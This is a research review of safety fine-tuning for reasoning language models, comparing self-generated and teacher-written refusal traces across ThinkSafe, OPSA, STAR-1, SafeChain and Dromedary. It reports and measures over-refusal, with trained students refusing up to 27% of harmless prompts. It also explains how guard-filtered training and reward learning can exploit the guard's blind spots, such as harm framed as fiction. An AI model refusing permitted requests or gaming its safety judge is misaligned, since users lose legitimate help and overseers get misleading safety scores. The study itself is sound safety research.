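Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's gains over ThinkSafe to training on live output, but the methods differ in other ways too. OPSA trains on full sets of probabilities instead of single tokens, and its teacher, unlike ThinkSafe's frozen copy, is told to be helpful on harmless prompts. OPSA's teacher may also have had a stricter refusal instruction, since an appendix traces one of the ThinkSafe models to Lee and colleagues' own release, which used their two-sentence version. For every method, Fu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best safety score on the same tests they report, so all the scores are probably a little too high.

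Against attacks that adapt to the model, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 combinations of model and attack. It helped most against attacks that interfere with the start of a response, as expected from its early safety signal. It helped least against attacks that repeatedly revise a request based on the model's replies. Against these, three of the five students did worse with OPSA than with ThinkSafe.

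### Refusing harmless requests

Two results in the comparison are unfavorable to self-generated traces. The first concerns the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which the original ThinkSafe evaluation left out. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each student refused.

| Student | Untrained | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
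| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 14.6 | 8.1 |

ThinkSafe's students refused up to 27% of these prompts, even though their training data included the model's own helpful answers to thousands of harmless WildJailbreak requests. XSTest, the only over-refusal test in the original evaluation, barely shows this problem. ThinkSafe's Qwen3-0.6B student refused 24.4% of the prompts here but only 5.1% of those in XSTest. SafeChain's students had low refusal rates, but they also answered far more harmful requests. On Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain's average harmful-response rate was 46.7%, against 19.0% for ThinkSafe. OPSA refused fewer harmless prompts than ThinkSafe on four of the five students but many more on Qwen3-1.7B, where it refused a fifth of them.

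Second, SafeChain's students kept more reasoning ability than ThinkSafe's on Qwen3-8B (84.3 against 83.3) and R1-Distill-1.5B (59.8 against 57.6). This should not happen if training on the student's own text always preserves reasoning best. But most of the difference again comes from HumanEval. Without that test, ThinkSafe leads by 1.5 points on Qwen3-8B and trails by about half a point on R1-Distill-1.5B.

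A third comparison seems to me more damaging.

The original ThinkSafe runs used LoRA, and Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score fell only from 71.7 to 70.7. With full fine-tuning, ThinkSafe lowered the score from 75.7 to 62.3, about as much as SafeChain's traces did (61.4). The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and length limit, but ThinkSafe's very small safety tax is probably due in large part to LoRA.

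Liu and colleagues later retested these methods, using the official code and settings for OPSA, ThinkSafe and STAR-1. They also tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the student writes several responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each cell gives the average percentage of safe responses, the percentage of harmless requests refused, and the reasoning average.

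| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| STAR-1 | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
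| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

OPSA was again safer than ThinkSafe on every model, by 23 points on R1-Distill-7B. But it refused two to four times as many harmless requests, and its lead in reasoning disappeared on both Qwen3 models. These over-refusal results come from XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest, so they don't directly conflict with those on WildJailbreak.

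The retest also helps explain why STAR-1 did much worse in the ThinkSafe paper. With STAR-1's official settings, the 7-billion-parameter student gave safe responses to 87.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, close to the 87.6% its developers reported. The weaker result therefore probably came from how the ThinkSafe team trained the student.

### What live training costs

Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison of fixed and live training text on Qwen3-0.6B. Their version of on-policy self-distillation, which is not OPSA itself, uses their two-sentence refusal instruction, adds no instruction on harmless prompts, and minimises only KL(student‖teacher). In the table, a lower safety average is better, and the hours include data generation.

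| Method | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

Training on live output improved safety by less than a point and reasoning by 1.7 points over plain ThinkSafe, but took twelve times as long. GRPO produced a clearly less safe student. Its reward is a single score for the whole response, so it doesn't show the student which tokens were wrong.

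The variant in the second row keeps the fixed text but trains on the frozen copy's full probabilities for harmless prompts. It matched or beat live training in less than a tenth of the time, so part of OPSA's advantage may come from using full probabilities at each token rather than from the live text. Training on fixed refusals with full probabilities from OPSA's strict teacher would separate the two effects, but neither team tried it.

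Length limits can reduce the time live training takes. Liu and colleagues report that, on the same amount of data, EOPSA took 49% less time to generate responses and 28% less time to train than ordinary on-policy self-distillation.

### When self-distillation harms reasoning

Giving a teacher model too much information can make its student worse. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied this in mathematics. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 hard problems, with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182 expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". With the solution, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such expressions.

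The team then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 of its own correct unguided responses and 800 of its own correct guided ones. Training on the unguided responses lowered its AIME 2024 score only from 54.8 to 51.0. Training on the guided responses lowered that score to 20.2 and its MATH500 score from 92.2 to 65.5. The same model wrote both datasets, but with different prompts, so training a student on its own correct responses can still greatly reduce its math performance.

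On-policy self-distillation, which trains on the student's live output, still lowered the AIME score by about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from those solutions made the drop smaller. Kim and colleagues also penalised ten words of uncertainty during GRPO, and performance fell in a similar way, though by less. This suggests that expressing uncertainty helps the model catch mistakes. Self-distillation worked well when training covered a small or repetitive set of problems, but poorly when the model had to generalise to unfamiliar ones.

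A refusal instruction reveals much less than a worked solution. It gives the verdict on a harmful request and contains nothing about mathematics, so there is less reason to expect a collapse in reasoning. It could still teach the student to reach verdicts too confidently, which would fit the over-refusal in OPSA's results. However, nobody appears to have counted how often OPSA's students express uncertainty.

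Longer safety instructions have had a similar effect. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads both images and text, with a teacher that saw a written set of safety principles. The student's responses became shorter, more uniform and more cautious. On one set of prompts, judges preferred its answers to the original model's for safety 64.5% of the time but for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The principles had made the teacher terse, and minimising KL(student‖teacher) pushed the student further that way, because this direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises anything the teacher would rarely write. The student's answers shared few words with the principles, so it was not copying them.

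PolicyAlign uses the same direction of KL with a written policy and reports no such collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues found that the student fully answered 94.4% of harmless XSTest prompts before training, 88.8% after live training, and 81.6% when trained instead on fixed answers from a stronger model. They trained for only 50 steps, on the prompts where the policy changed the model's behaviour most. They also tested knowledge, science and mathematics but did not compare the helpfulness of open-ended answers, so they could have missed the kind of decline Wen and colleagues found.

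OPSA and ThinkSafe never update their frozen copy of the model, but both teams suggest refreshing it as the student improves. Liu and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary on-policy self-distillation, replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps. The average safe rate rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the average reasoning score fell from 60.5 to 55.4. Kim and colleagues found that even a slowly changing teacher harmed mathematics performance more than a fixed one, because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which makes the next student more confident still. STAR-S avoided this in its second round by retraining the original model on the improved traces.

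## Does the writer of the traces explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues report that their smallest student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave harmful responses to 6.7% of StrongREJECT prompts after training on STAR-1. Lee and colleagues trained the same model on the same thousand traces, and it gave harmful responses to 77.0% of the prompts. Before training, the two teams measured almost the same rate, 81.8% and 82.1%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces in both experiments, so the writer explains none of the 70-point gap.

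This gap is larger than most of the differences between self-generated and teacher-distilled traces, so comparing headline results across papers provides only weak evidence about who should write the traces.

### One dataset, several results

The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT prompts that got a harmful response before and after training on STAR-1.

| Student | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
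|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.8 → 6.7 | 82.1 → 77.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.9 → 1.0 | 63.6 → 47.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.9 → 0.0 | 54.0 → 3.5 |

As with the WildJailbreak results, the difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues updated every weight, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues' set-up trains only about 4.4 million parameters, a quarter of one percent of the total. LoRA was enough for the Llama-based student but not for the other two, and it is unclear why.

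Results for SafeChain vary in the same way. After training on its 40,000 examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter student gave harmful responses to 35.1% of StrongREJECT prompts in the STAR-1 paper, 47.0% in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (the OPSA paper) and 76.7% in the ThinkSafe paper. Only the ThinkSafe paper used LoRA.

The training method can change which writer's traces give better results. With LoRA, this student did slightly better on StrongREJECT after training on its own traces (74.1% harmful responses) than on SafeChain's (76.7%). When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning, SafeChain's traces did better (47.0%) than the student's own (57.5%). On HarmBench, the student's own traces did better under both methods.

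Estimates of the safety tax are no more stable. In the original experiment, training on STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's average reasoning score by 3.0 points. Xie and colleagues trained a different student, s1.1-7B, at five times the learning rate, and it lost 17.1 points. The two averages cover different tests, but both include MATH500, where the original student gained 1.2 points and s1.1-7B lost 27.1. The s1.1 series learned to reason from about a thousand examples, far fewer than DeepSeek used for its distilled models, so its reasoning may also be easier to disrupt.

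The next table compares the main pipelines. OpenAI's is missing because it relies on unpublished data.

| Pipeline | Writer | Prompts | Examples | Training | Filter | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | WildJailbreak | 40,000 | Full | Llama Guard, five safe out of five | Llama Guard |
| RealSafe-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | PKU-SafeRLHF, JailbreakV-28k | 15,000 | Supervised, one pass | Explicit refusal | StrongREJECT scorer |
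| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 18 datasets | 1,000 | Full, rate 1e-5 | GPT-4o, full marks | Llama Guard |
| ThinkSafe | Student | SafeChain's | Up to 40,000 | LoRA, rate 1e-5 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 |
| DGR | Student, from outside traces | Those of STAR-1, R1-ACT or DirectRefusal | About 1,000 | Full, rate 5e-5 | Length and stock phrases | Llama Guard, checked by hand |
| OPSA | Student, during training | SafeChain's | No fixed texts | Full, rate 1e-5 | None | Llama Guard |

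STAR-1 and ThinkSafe differ in the writer and in nearly everything else except the judge. SafeChain and ThinkSafe are easier to compare because they share their prompts, and Lee and colleagues and Fu and colleagues each trained students on both, side by side. Across the five students and three reasoning tests (GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA) that the two teams have in common, ThinkSafe leads SafeChain by an average of 1.7 points with LoRA and 0.5 points with full fine-tuning. Even this small lead may not come from the writer, because ThinkSafe's writer was instructed to refuse and SafeChain's was not.

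### When the filter is also the judge

ThinkSafe and SafeChain both use Llama Guard to filter the training responses and to judge the trained model, which can make a method look safer than it is. The filter removes the harmful responses that the guard detects and keeps those it misses. A student trained on the remaining responses will tend to produce the kinds of harm the guard misses, and the guard will miss them again in the test.

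Suppose a guard catches 95% of plainly harmful responses but only 20% of harmful responses written as fiction. These figures are invented.

| | Plain harm | Harm in fiction | True harmful rate | Rate the guard reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| After training | 2% | 15% | 17% | 5% |

Harmful responses have become three times rarer, though the guard measures an eightfold drop. Harmful responses of the fictional kind have become more common.

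Using Llama Guard to judge both ThinkSafe and STAR-1 could distort a comparison of writers, because Llama Guard also filtered ThinkSafe's data, while GPT-4o filtered STAR-1's. This probably gives ThinkSafe only a small advantage, because Llama Guard rejected so few of its responses. Even for R1-Distill-1.5B, where Llama Guard rejected the most, filtering with WildGuard instead changed the safety average only from 42.2 to 43.2.

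A guard model can influence the data without filtering any responses. Llama Guard affected which prompts SafeChain, ThinkSafe and OPSA used, through SafeChain's five-out-of-five rule. It also affected the choice of OPSA's refusal instruction, in a trial on HarmBench requests, and then scored the trained OPSA students on HarmBench.

The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit the guard's mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang chose Llama Guard partly because they could use it as both the reward and the judge at low cost. Using a different judge for the final test would remove the most direct form of this bias.

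### How much of a difference is noise?

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves 40% of them with one attempt each, the standard error of its score, the typical size of a chance error, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.089$$

or 8.9 points. It is usually smaller because a model solves some problems every time and others never. For the difference between two such scores, the limit is 12.6 points.

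The STAR-1 results rest on one attempt per problem, so chance on AIME alone could shift one student's reasoning average by about 2.5 points. It could shift the mean over all five students by about 1.1 points, which is as much as the average loss that Wang and colleagues report. They had the model always choose its most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, but a small change in the weights can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

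Lee and colleagues made eight attempts per problem, which lowers the largest difference that sampling could explain to about 4.5 points. R1-Distill-1.5B gained 11.7 points on AIME after ThinkSafe training and 8.8 in the WildGuard version, so sampling is unlikely to explain either gain. But AIME had only 30 problems, and the gains may not carry over to others.

Results also vary between training runs. No team repeated its main runs with different random seeds, but the WildGuard version of ThinkSafe is a rough repeat because it uses almost the same data. Across the four Qwen3 students and the two smaller DeepSeek ones, the safety and reasoning averages differed by about one point at most between versions. By that standard, most of ThinkSafe's safety gains are well beyond chance, but many of the differences in reasoning between methods are not. Full fine-tuning can be less stable. In the DGR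 experiments, two runs that should have scored about the same differed by 12.6 points.

### Same instruction, different writer

Lee and colleagues also came closer to isolating the effect of the writer by giving other models the same refusal instruction and training the student on the traces those models wrote.

They first tried larger models from the same series. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote traces for Qwen3-0.6B, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models wrote them for R1-Distill-1.5B. Larger writers did not consistently produce a better balance of safety and reasoning. The results take the form of a ratio, the gain in reasoning divided by the gain in safety. With self-generated traces, the scores in the main results give

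$$\text{Qwen3-0.6B: } \frac{-0.98}{18.57} \approx -0.05 \qquad \text{R1-Distill-1.5B: } \frac{3.53}{8.04} \approx 0.44$$

For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio was also negative with every larger writer. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the ratio was positive with the 8-billion-parameter writer, but smaller than with the student's own traces.

The ratio does not show how large either change is. A writer that adds 20 points of safety and 2 points of reasoning gets a ratio of 0.1, while one that adds 1 point of safety and 0.5 points of reasoning gets 0.5. Most developers would prefer the first. These results therefore do not show that larger teachers made the students less safe.

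In the second experiment, two models of similar size from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, trained on each other's traces. R1-Distill-1.5B's safety average (lower is safer) fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen3-1.7B's traces, compared with 8.0 points after training on its own.

Reasoning got worse in both directions. Qwen3-1.7B's average fell by 22.6 points, from 64.9 to about 42, far more than noise could explain. That left it well below the 53.8 of the DeepSeek model whose traces it had learned from. Yet the DeepSeek model's reasoning average rose by 3.5 points when it trained on traces it had written under the same instruction, so the effect of a writer's traces evidently depends on which student learns from them.

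Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing a teacher of similar size does not prevent a loss of reasoning, and the exchange supports this. It is less clear whether the Qwen student lost so much because the traces were unfamiliar or because a weaker model wrote them. SafeChain's traces also came from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, but one with 70 billion parameters. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on them with the same LoRA settings, it lost only 3.9 points. Both sets of traces came from outside the Qwen family, so the much larger loss with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces probably has more to do with their quality than their unfamiliarity.

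The loss in the other direction is better evidence that unfamiliar text does harm by itself. Poor quality can't explain it, because Qwen3-1.7B reasons better than R1-Distill-1.5B.

An exchange between Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a similar result. Reasoning fell for both models, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's safety improved by 25.3%. If that figure is in percentage points, as in the smaller exchange, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's safety average rose 11 points more with Qwen3-8B's traces than with its own.

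Two experiments by other teams also held the instruction fixed. In STAR-S, traces from all three larger writers made the DeepSeek student safer than its own traces did under plain context distillation. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that changing the instruction affected safety far more than changing the outside writer. So the writer matters for safety, but a student's own traces are often not the safest, and the instruction can matter more.

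### Can a teacher be too strong?

If unfamiliar reasoning is hard for a student to learn, a very capable teacher might be a poor choice. The idea came from research outside safety. Lee and colleagues credit the term "small model learnability gap" to *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a paper by several members of the SafeChain team.

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar effect in safety training. The method teaches small chat models to reason about disguised harmful requests and answer everything else directly. To choose a teacher, the team gave various models a safety policy and had them write traces for 10,000 of the STAR-1 team's prompts. The team then removed the harmful responses with Llama Guard 3 and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the rest.

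Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger models' reasoning was too complex for the student. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was too weak a teacher. It sometimes answered harmful requests, and the student learned poorly from its traces even after filtering. The team chose the 14-billion-parameter model from the same series.

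The comparison used one student model and 250 test prompts. If about a quarter of the responses are harmful, the difference in harmful-response rates between two teachers has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

Pathmanathan and Huang dispute the finding in their April 2026 paper. They paired each of seven teachers with each of six students, for 42 pairs. The teachers were six DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. All seven wrote traces for the STAR-1 team's prompts under the same policies. The students were chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained with the same LoRA settings.

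Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. The table gives results for three of the teachers. Each cell shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The second column shows attack success before this training.

| Student | Before | Teacher: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
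|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 / 12.3 | 16.4 / 17.3 | 11.6 / 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 20.0 / 17.2 | 21.4 / 33.8 | 11.0 / 31.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | – | 18.2 / 25.0 | 24.3 / 33.8 | 41.0 / 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 / 20.0 | 21.9 / 45.0 | 26.5 / 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8 | 20.0 / 24.0 | 22.4 / 65.6 | 25.0 / 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4 | 22.2 / 44.2 | 17.8 / 68.4 | 9.8 / 77.4 |
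| Mean | – | 20.2 / 23.8 | 20.7 / 44.0 | 20.8 / 39.2 |

On average, the three teachers produced equally safe students, even though the largest teacher is more than five times the size of the smallest. Individual teacher-student pairs differed greatly: the Llama-based teacher produced both the safest student in the table, Qwen2.5-14B, and the least safe, Gemma-3-1B. With 2,000 test prompts, the standard error of each attack rate is about one point, so sampling of test prompts can't account for such gaps.

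Sharing a model family with the teacher did not reliably help the student either. The Llama-based teacher was the best of the three for the Llama student, but also for the smallest and largest Qwen students. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Shi and colleagues used, the attack rates with the three teachers were within five points of one another. A test with 250 prompts could easily have ranked those teachers differently.

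The teacher made a bigger difference to general ability. Students of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 23.8% of GSM8K problems on average, while students of the 7-billion-parameter teacher solved 44.0%. Pathmanathan and Huang report that Qwen2.5-14B lost 48 to 57% of its general ability after training on the smallest teacher's traces. Some of that loss may come from answers cut off by the study's 2,048-token limit. Still, the result fits the exchange experiment, where traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model badly damaged a student that reasoned better than that model did.

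Some of the harm that remained also came from behaviour that training had failed to change, whatever the teacher wrote. Pathmanathan and Huang averaged the KL divergence from the trained student to the original one over the tokens of each response, and found that unsafe answers were closer to the original student. This pattern persisted after reinforcement learning. Some closeness is to be expected, because a student that complies as it did before training will resemble its earlier self.

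These results may not apply to reasoning models. A chat model has to learn from the teacher both how to write a trace and when to refuse, so a weak teacher can damage its general ability by teaching it to reason badly. A Qwen3 or DeepSeek student can already reason. The grid also contains no self-generated traces, so it only compares outside teachers with one another.

### What a decisive experiment would hold equal

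A fair test would give every writer the same prompts and instruction, then train a separate copy of one student model on each writer's traces. Several less obvious details would also have to match.

- **Prompts after filtering:** a filter rejects different responses from different writers, so the test should use only prompts for which every writer produced an acceptable response.
- **Harmless examples:** the student's own answers to harmless prompts should stay in every version while the writer of the refusals changes. A second set of runs could do the reverse. Lee and colleagues' exchange seems to have changed both together.
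- **Length:** one writer's traces may be several times as long as another's, which changes how much text the student trains on.
- **Training:** every version needs the same choice of full fine-tuning or LoRA, but a separate search for the best learning rate, because a rate that suits 40,000 familiar examples may not suit 1,000 unfamiliar ones.
- **Judging:** the safety judge should have played no part in filtering the data or choosing the instruction.
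- **Repeats:** each version needs several training runs, and the reasoning tests need more problems than AIME offers. To reduce the standard error of a difference on AIME to one point, each model could need as many as 160 attempts per problem.

An experiment should compare traces written by the student, an unrelated model that reasons about equally well, and larger models from the student's family and from another. If the student's own traces preserved its reasoning better than the unrelated model's did, familiarity would be the likely reason. If the larger models' traces then made the student safer, that would suggest the writer's competence as the reason.

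Separating the reasoning in a trace from its wording would also help, since one model can supply the reasoning and another the wording.

| | Student's wording | Teacher's wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Student's reasoning** | ThinkSafe | Teacher rewrites the student's traces |
| **Teacher's reasoning** | DGR | SafeChain, RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 |

None of these pipelines uses the combination in the top right. If unfamiliar wording causes the safety tax, having a teacher rewrite the student's traces should lower the student's reasoning scores about as much as ordinary distillation does. If the scores don't fall, the wording is probably not the cause.

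Fu and colleagues' comparison of SafeChain and ThinkSafe under full fine-tuning meets several of these conditions, but it changes the instruction as well as the writer. Lee and colleagues' exchange keeps the instruction fixed, but the two models differ in ability as well as style. A fuller version need not take much compute for a small student. At ThinkSafe's 2.6 hours per run for Qwen3-0.6B, training on traces by six writers, with three runs each, would take about two days.

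## What counts as self-alignment

Comparing a student's traces with a teacher's requires a rule for which traces count as the student's own. Recent papers use "self-generated" for pipelines that rely on other models' prompts, labels, guards or instructions, though an influential early use of "self-alignment" was much stricter.

### Dromedary: fewer than 300 lines from people

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary from LLaMA-65b, a 65-billion-parameter Meta language model with no alignment training. People wrote 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples, fewer than 300 lines in all. LLaMA produced the rest of the training text in four stages.

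1. LLaMA wrote new prompts modelled on the seeds, including questions that a model is likely to get wrong, such as ones about future events.
2. It read each prompt along with the principles and examples, noted which principles applied, and answered.
3. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on the answers, after deleting the principles, examples and notes.
4. The resulting model's answers were often too short, so the team prompted it for fuller ones and trained the original LLaMA on those.

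Stage 3 is context distillation, as in deliberative alignment, but Dromedary was trained only on the answers, without the notes about the principles, which were the closest thing it had to a reasoning trace.

Sun and colleagues called this self-alignment "from scratch" because no aligned model such as ChatGPT or GPT-4 acted as a teacher. They contrasted Dromedary with Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 and ChatGPT. They argued that such models indirectly depend on all the human supervision used to train their teachers.

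Dromedary chose the more harmless of two answers in 91% of test cases, up from 71% for LLaMA and compared with 95% for ChatGPT. But it answered TruthfulQA's open questions truthfully only 72% of the time, compared with 84% for Vicuna, which has a fifth as many parameters.

Even Dromedary may have been influenced by ChatGPT. In one of its five worked examples, the assistant replies that "my knowledge extends only until September 2021", which was ChatGPT's cutoff date at the time, not LLaMA's.

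Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) also uses written principles, but it starts from a model already trained on human feedback. That model criticises and revises its finished answers, one principle at a time. Dromedary's method instead puts all the principles in LLaMA's prompt before it answers, so it can use only as many as fit there.

### Who supplies what

The table shows where each part of five later pipelines comes from.

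| | Prompts | Policy or instruction | Trace | Filter | Student's earlier reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | People at OpenAI | The model itself | A reward model that sees the policy | OpenAI's own |
| STAR-1 | 18 public datasets, sorted by GPT-4o | The research team, drawing on three companies' rules | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Traces by DeepSeek-R1 |
| ThinkSafe | SafeChain, with its harmful and benign labels | Two sentences by the research team | The student | Llama Guard 3 | DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen3 model |
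| DGR | STAR-1, R1-ACT or DirectRefusal | Whatever shaped the original data, plus a request to reword it | Outside sources, reworded by the student | Length and stock phrases | Probably traces by DeepSeek-R1 |
| OPSA | SafeChain, with its labels | GPT-5.5, from the team's brief | The student, corrected by a frozen copy | None | DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen3 model |

Lee and colleagues use no outside model to write ThinkSafe's traces, but they do rely on a guard model from Meta and on prompts that other teams collected and labelled. The labels are a less obvious dependence than the guard, but they probably matter more because they determine which prompts get the refusal instruction.

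One way to compare the two is to count the information in each decision. A yes-or-no decision that comes out "yes" with probability p carries

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. About 45% of SafeChain's prompts are harmful, so each label carries 0.99 bits, nearly the maximum. The guard rejected 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts, so each of its decisions carries 0.28 bits. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, where it rejected less than 0.4%, the figure is below 0.04. These numbers measure how much choosing each source did, and a rare rejection can still be an important one. But they suggest that ThinkSafe's student supplies the reasons for a refusal while people and models outside the pipeline supply the verdict.

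Dromedary's method required more of the model, because LLaMA had to decide for itself which prompts to decline. OpenAI's model also decides for itself, but it receives the policy for the prompt's category, and a reward model checks the result.

OPSA relies on the same labels as ThinkSafe, and its refusal instruction came from a much stronger model, GPT-5.5. The instruction's ban on "a safer or educational version" is a policy decision as well as a way to get refusals. A developer might prefer a model that declines to recommend a dangerous drug dose but explains the signs of an overdose. The ban came partly from the team, whose brief to GPT-5.5 already suggested blocking academic framings, hypotheticals and partial compliance, according to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*.

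### The students' ancestry

Every student in the table except OpenAI's had an outside teacher before its safety training began. Yamaguchi and colleagues, citing the developers' reports, describe how three of these models were trained to reason. DeepSeek fine-tuned two of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B by off-policy and on-policy distillation from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model that had been through several stages of reinforcement learning. The smaller model did not go through those stages. The on-policy distillation resembles OPSA, except that the teacher is a larger model instead of a frozen copy of the student.

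A self-generated trace can carry habits that the model learned from a teacher in earlier training. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B opens a trace with "Okay, so", it is probably repeating a phrase it learned from DeepSeek-R1. For this student, STAR-1 uses traces written by DeepSeek-R1, while ThinkSafe uses traces written by the student itself, which learned to write them by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

The students may have inherited safety behaviour as well as style. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the Llama-based student's traces and had the Qwen-based student continue from them. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over 15 attempts at the identity theft prompt, where 0 is refusal and 1 is full compliance.

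| Start of the trace | Llama-based student | Qwen-based student |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The two models give broadly similar results, and the researchers suggest that both may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1. Another possible explanation is that the first opening presents identity theft as the writer's own project, which many models might continue regardless of which model taught them. Testing the same openings on a Qwen3 model would help separate the two explanations.

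The distilled models may also have inherited DeepSeek-R1's way of reasoning without much of its caution, since they had no documented safety training stage of their own.

If shared ancestry made a teacher's traces easier to absorb, training on STAR-1 should lower the DeepSeek students' reasoning scores less than the Qwen3 students' scores. The results of Lee and colleagues show no sign of this. The three DeepSeek students lost 1.9 points on average, while the four Qwen3 students lost 0.1, or 1.0 without Qwen3-8B, whose untrained score was probably too low. These differences are small enough to be noise.

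### Three possible definitions

None of the five pipelines meets the standard of **no outside model anywhere**. Deliberative alignment comes close because OpenAI supplies every part, but its reward model is a separate judge. Dromedary comes closer, apart from the possible trace of ChatGPT in its examples. New models may no longer be able to meet the standard, since the web text used to train them includes a lot of writing by other models. Under Sun and colleagues' argument about indirect dependence, ThinkSafe and OPSA fail as Vicuna does, because their students first learned from a larger model.

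**No outside writer produces the traces.** Deliberative alignment, ThinkSafe and OPSA meet this definition, and STAR-1 does not. DGR falls in between because the student chooses the words but the decision and the argument come from elsewhere. This definition is the most practical because a reader can check it from the description of a pipeline, and it concerns the text that the student learns from. It does not cover who chose the verdicts or who taught the student to write.

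It also does not guarantee that the text resembles the student's ordinary writing, because Liu and colleagues found that a safety instruction can change a model's style considerably.

On one view, safety training counts as self-alignment if it brings out knowledge the student already had, whoever wrote the examples. Xie and colleagues favour the explanation that safety training brings out existing knowledge, because ten examples were enough to make their student refuse.

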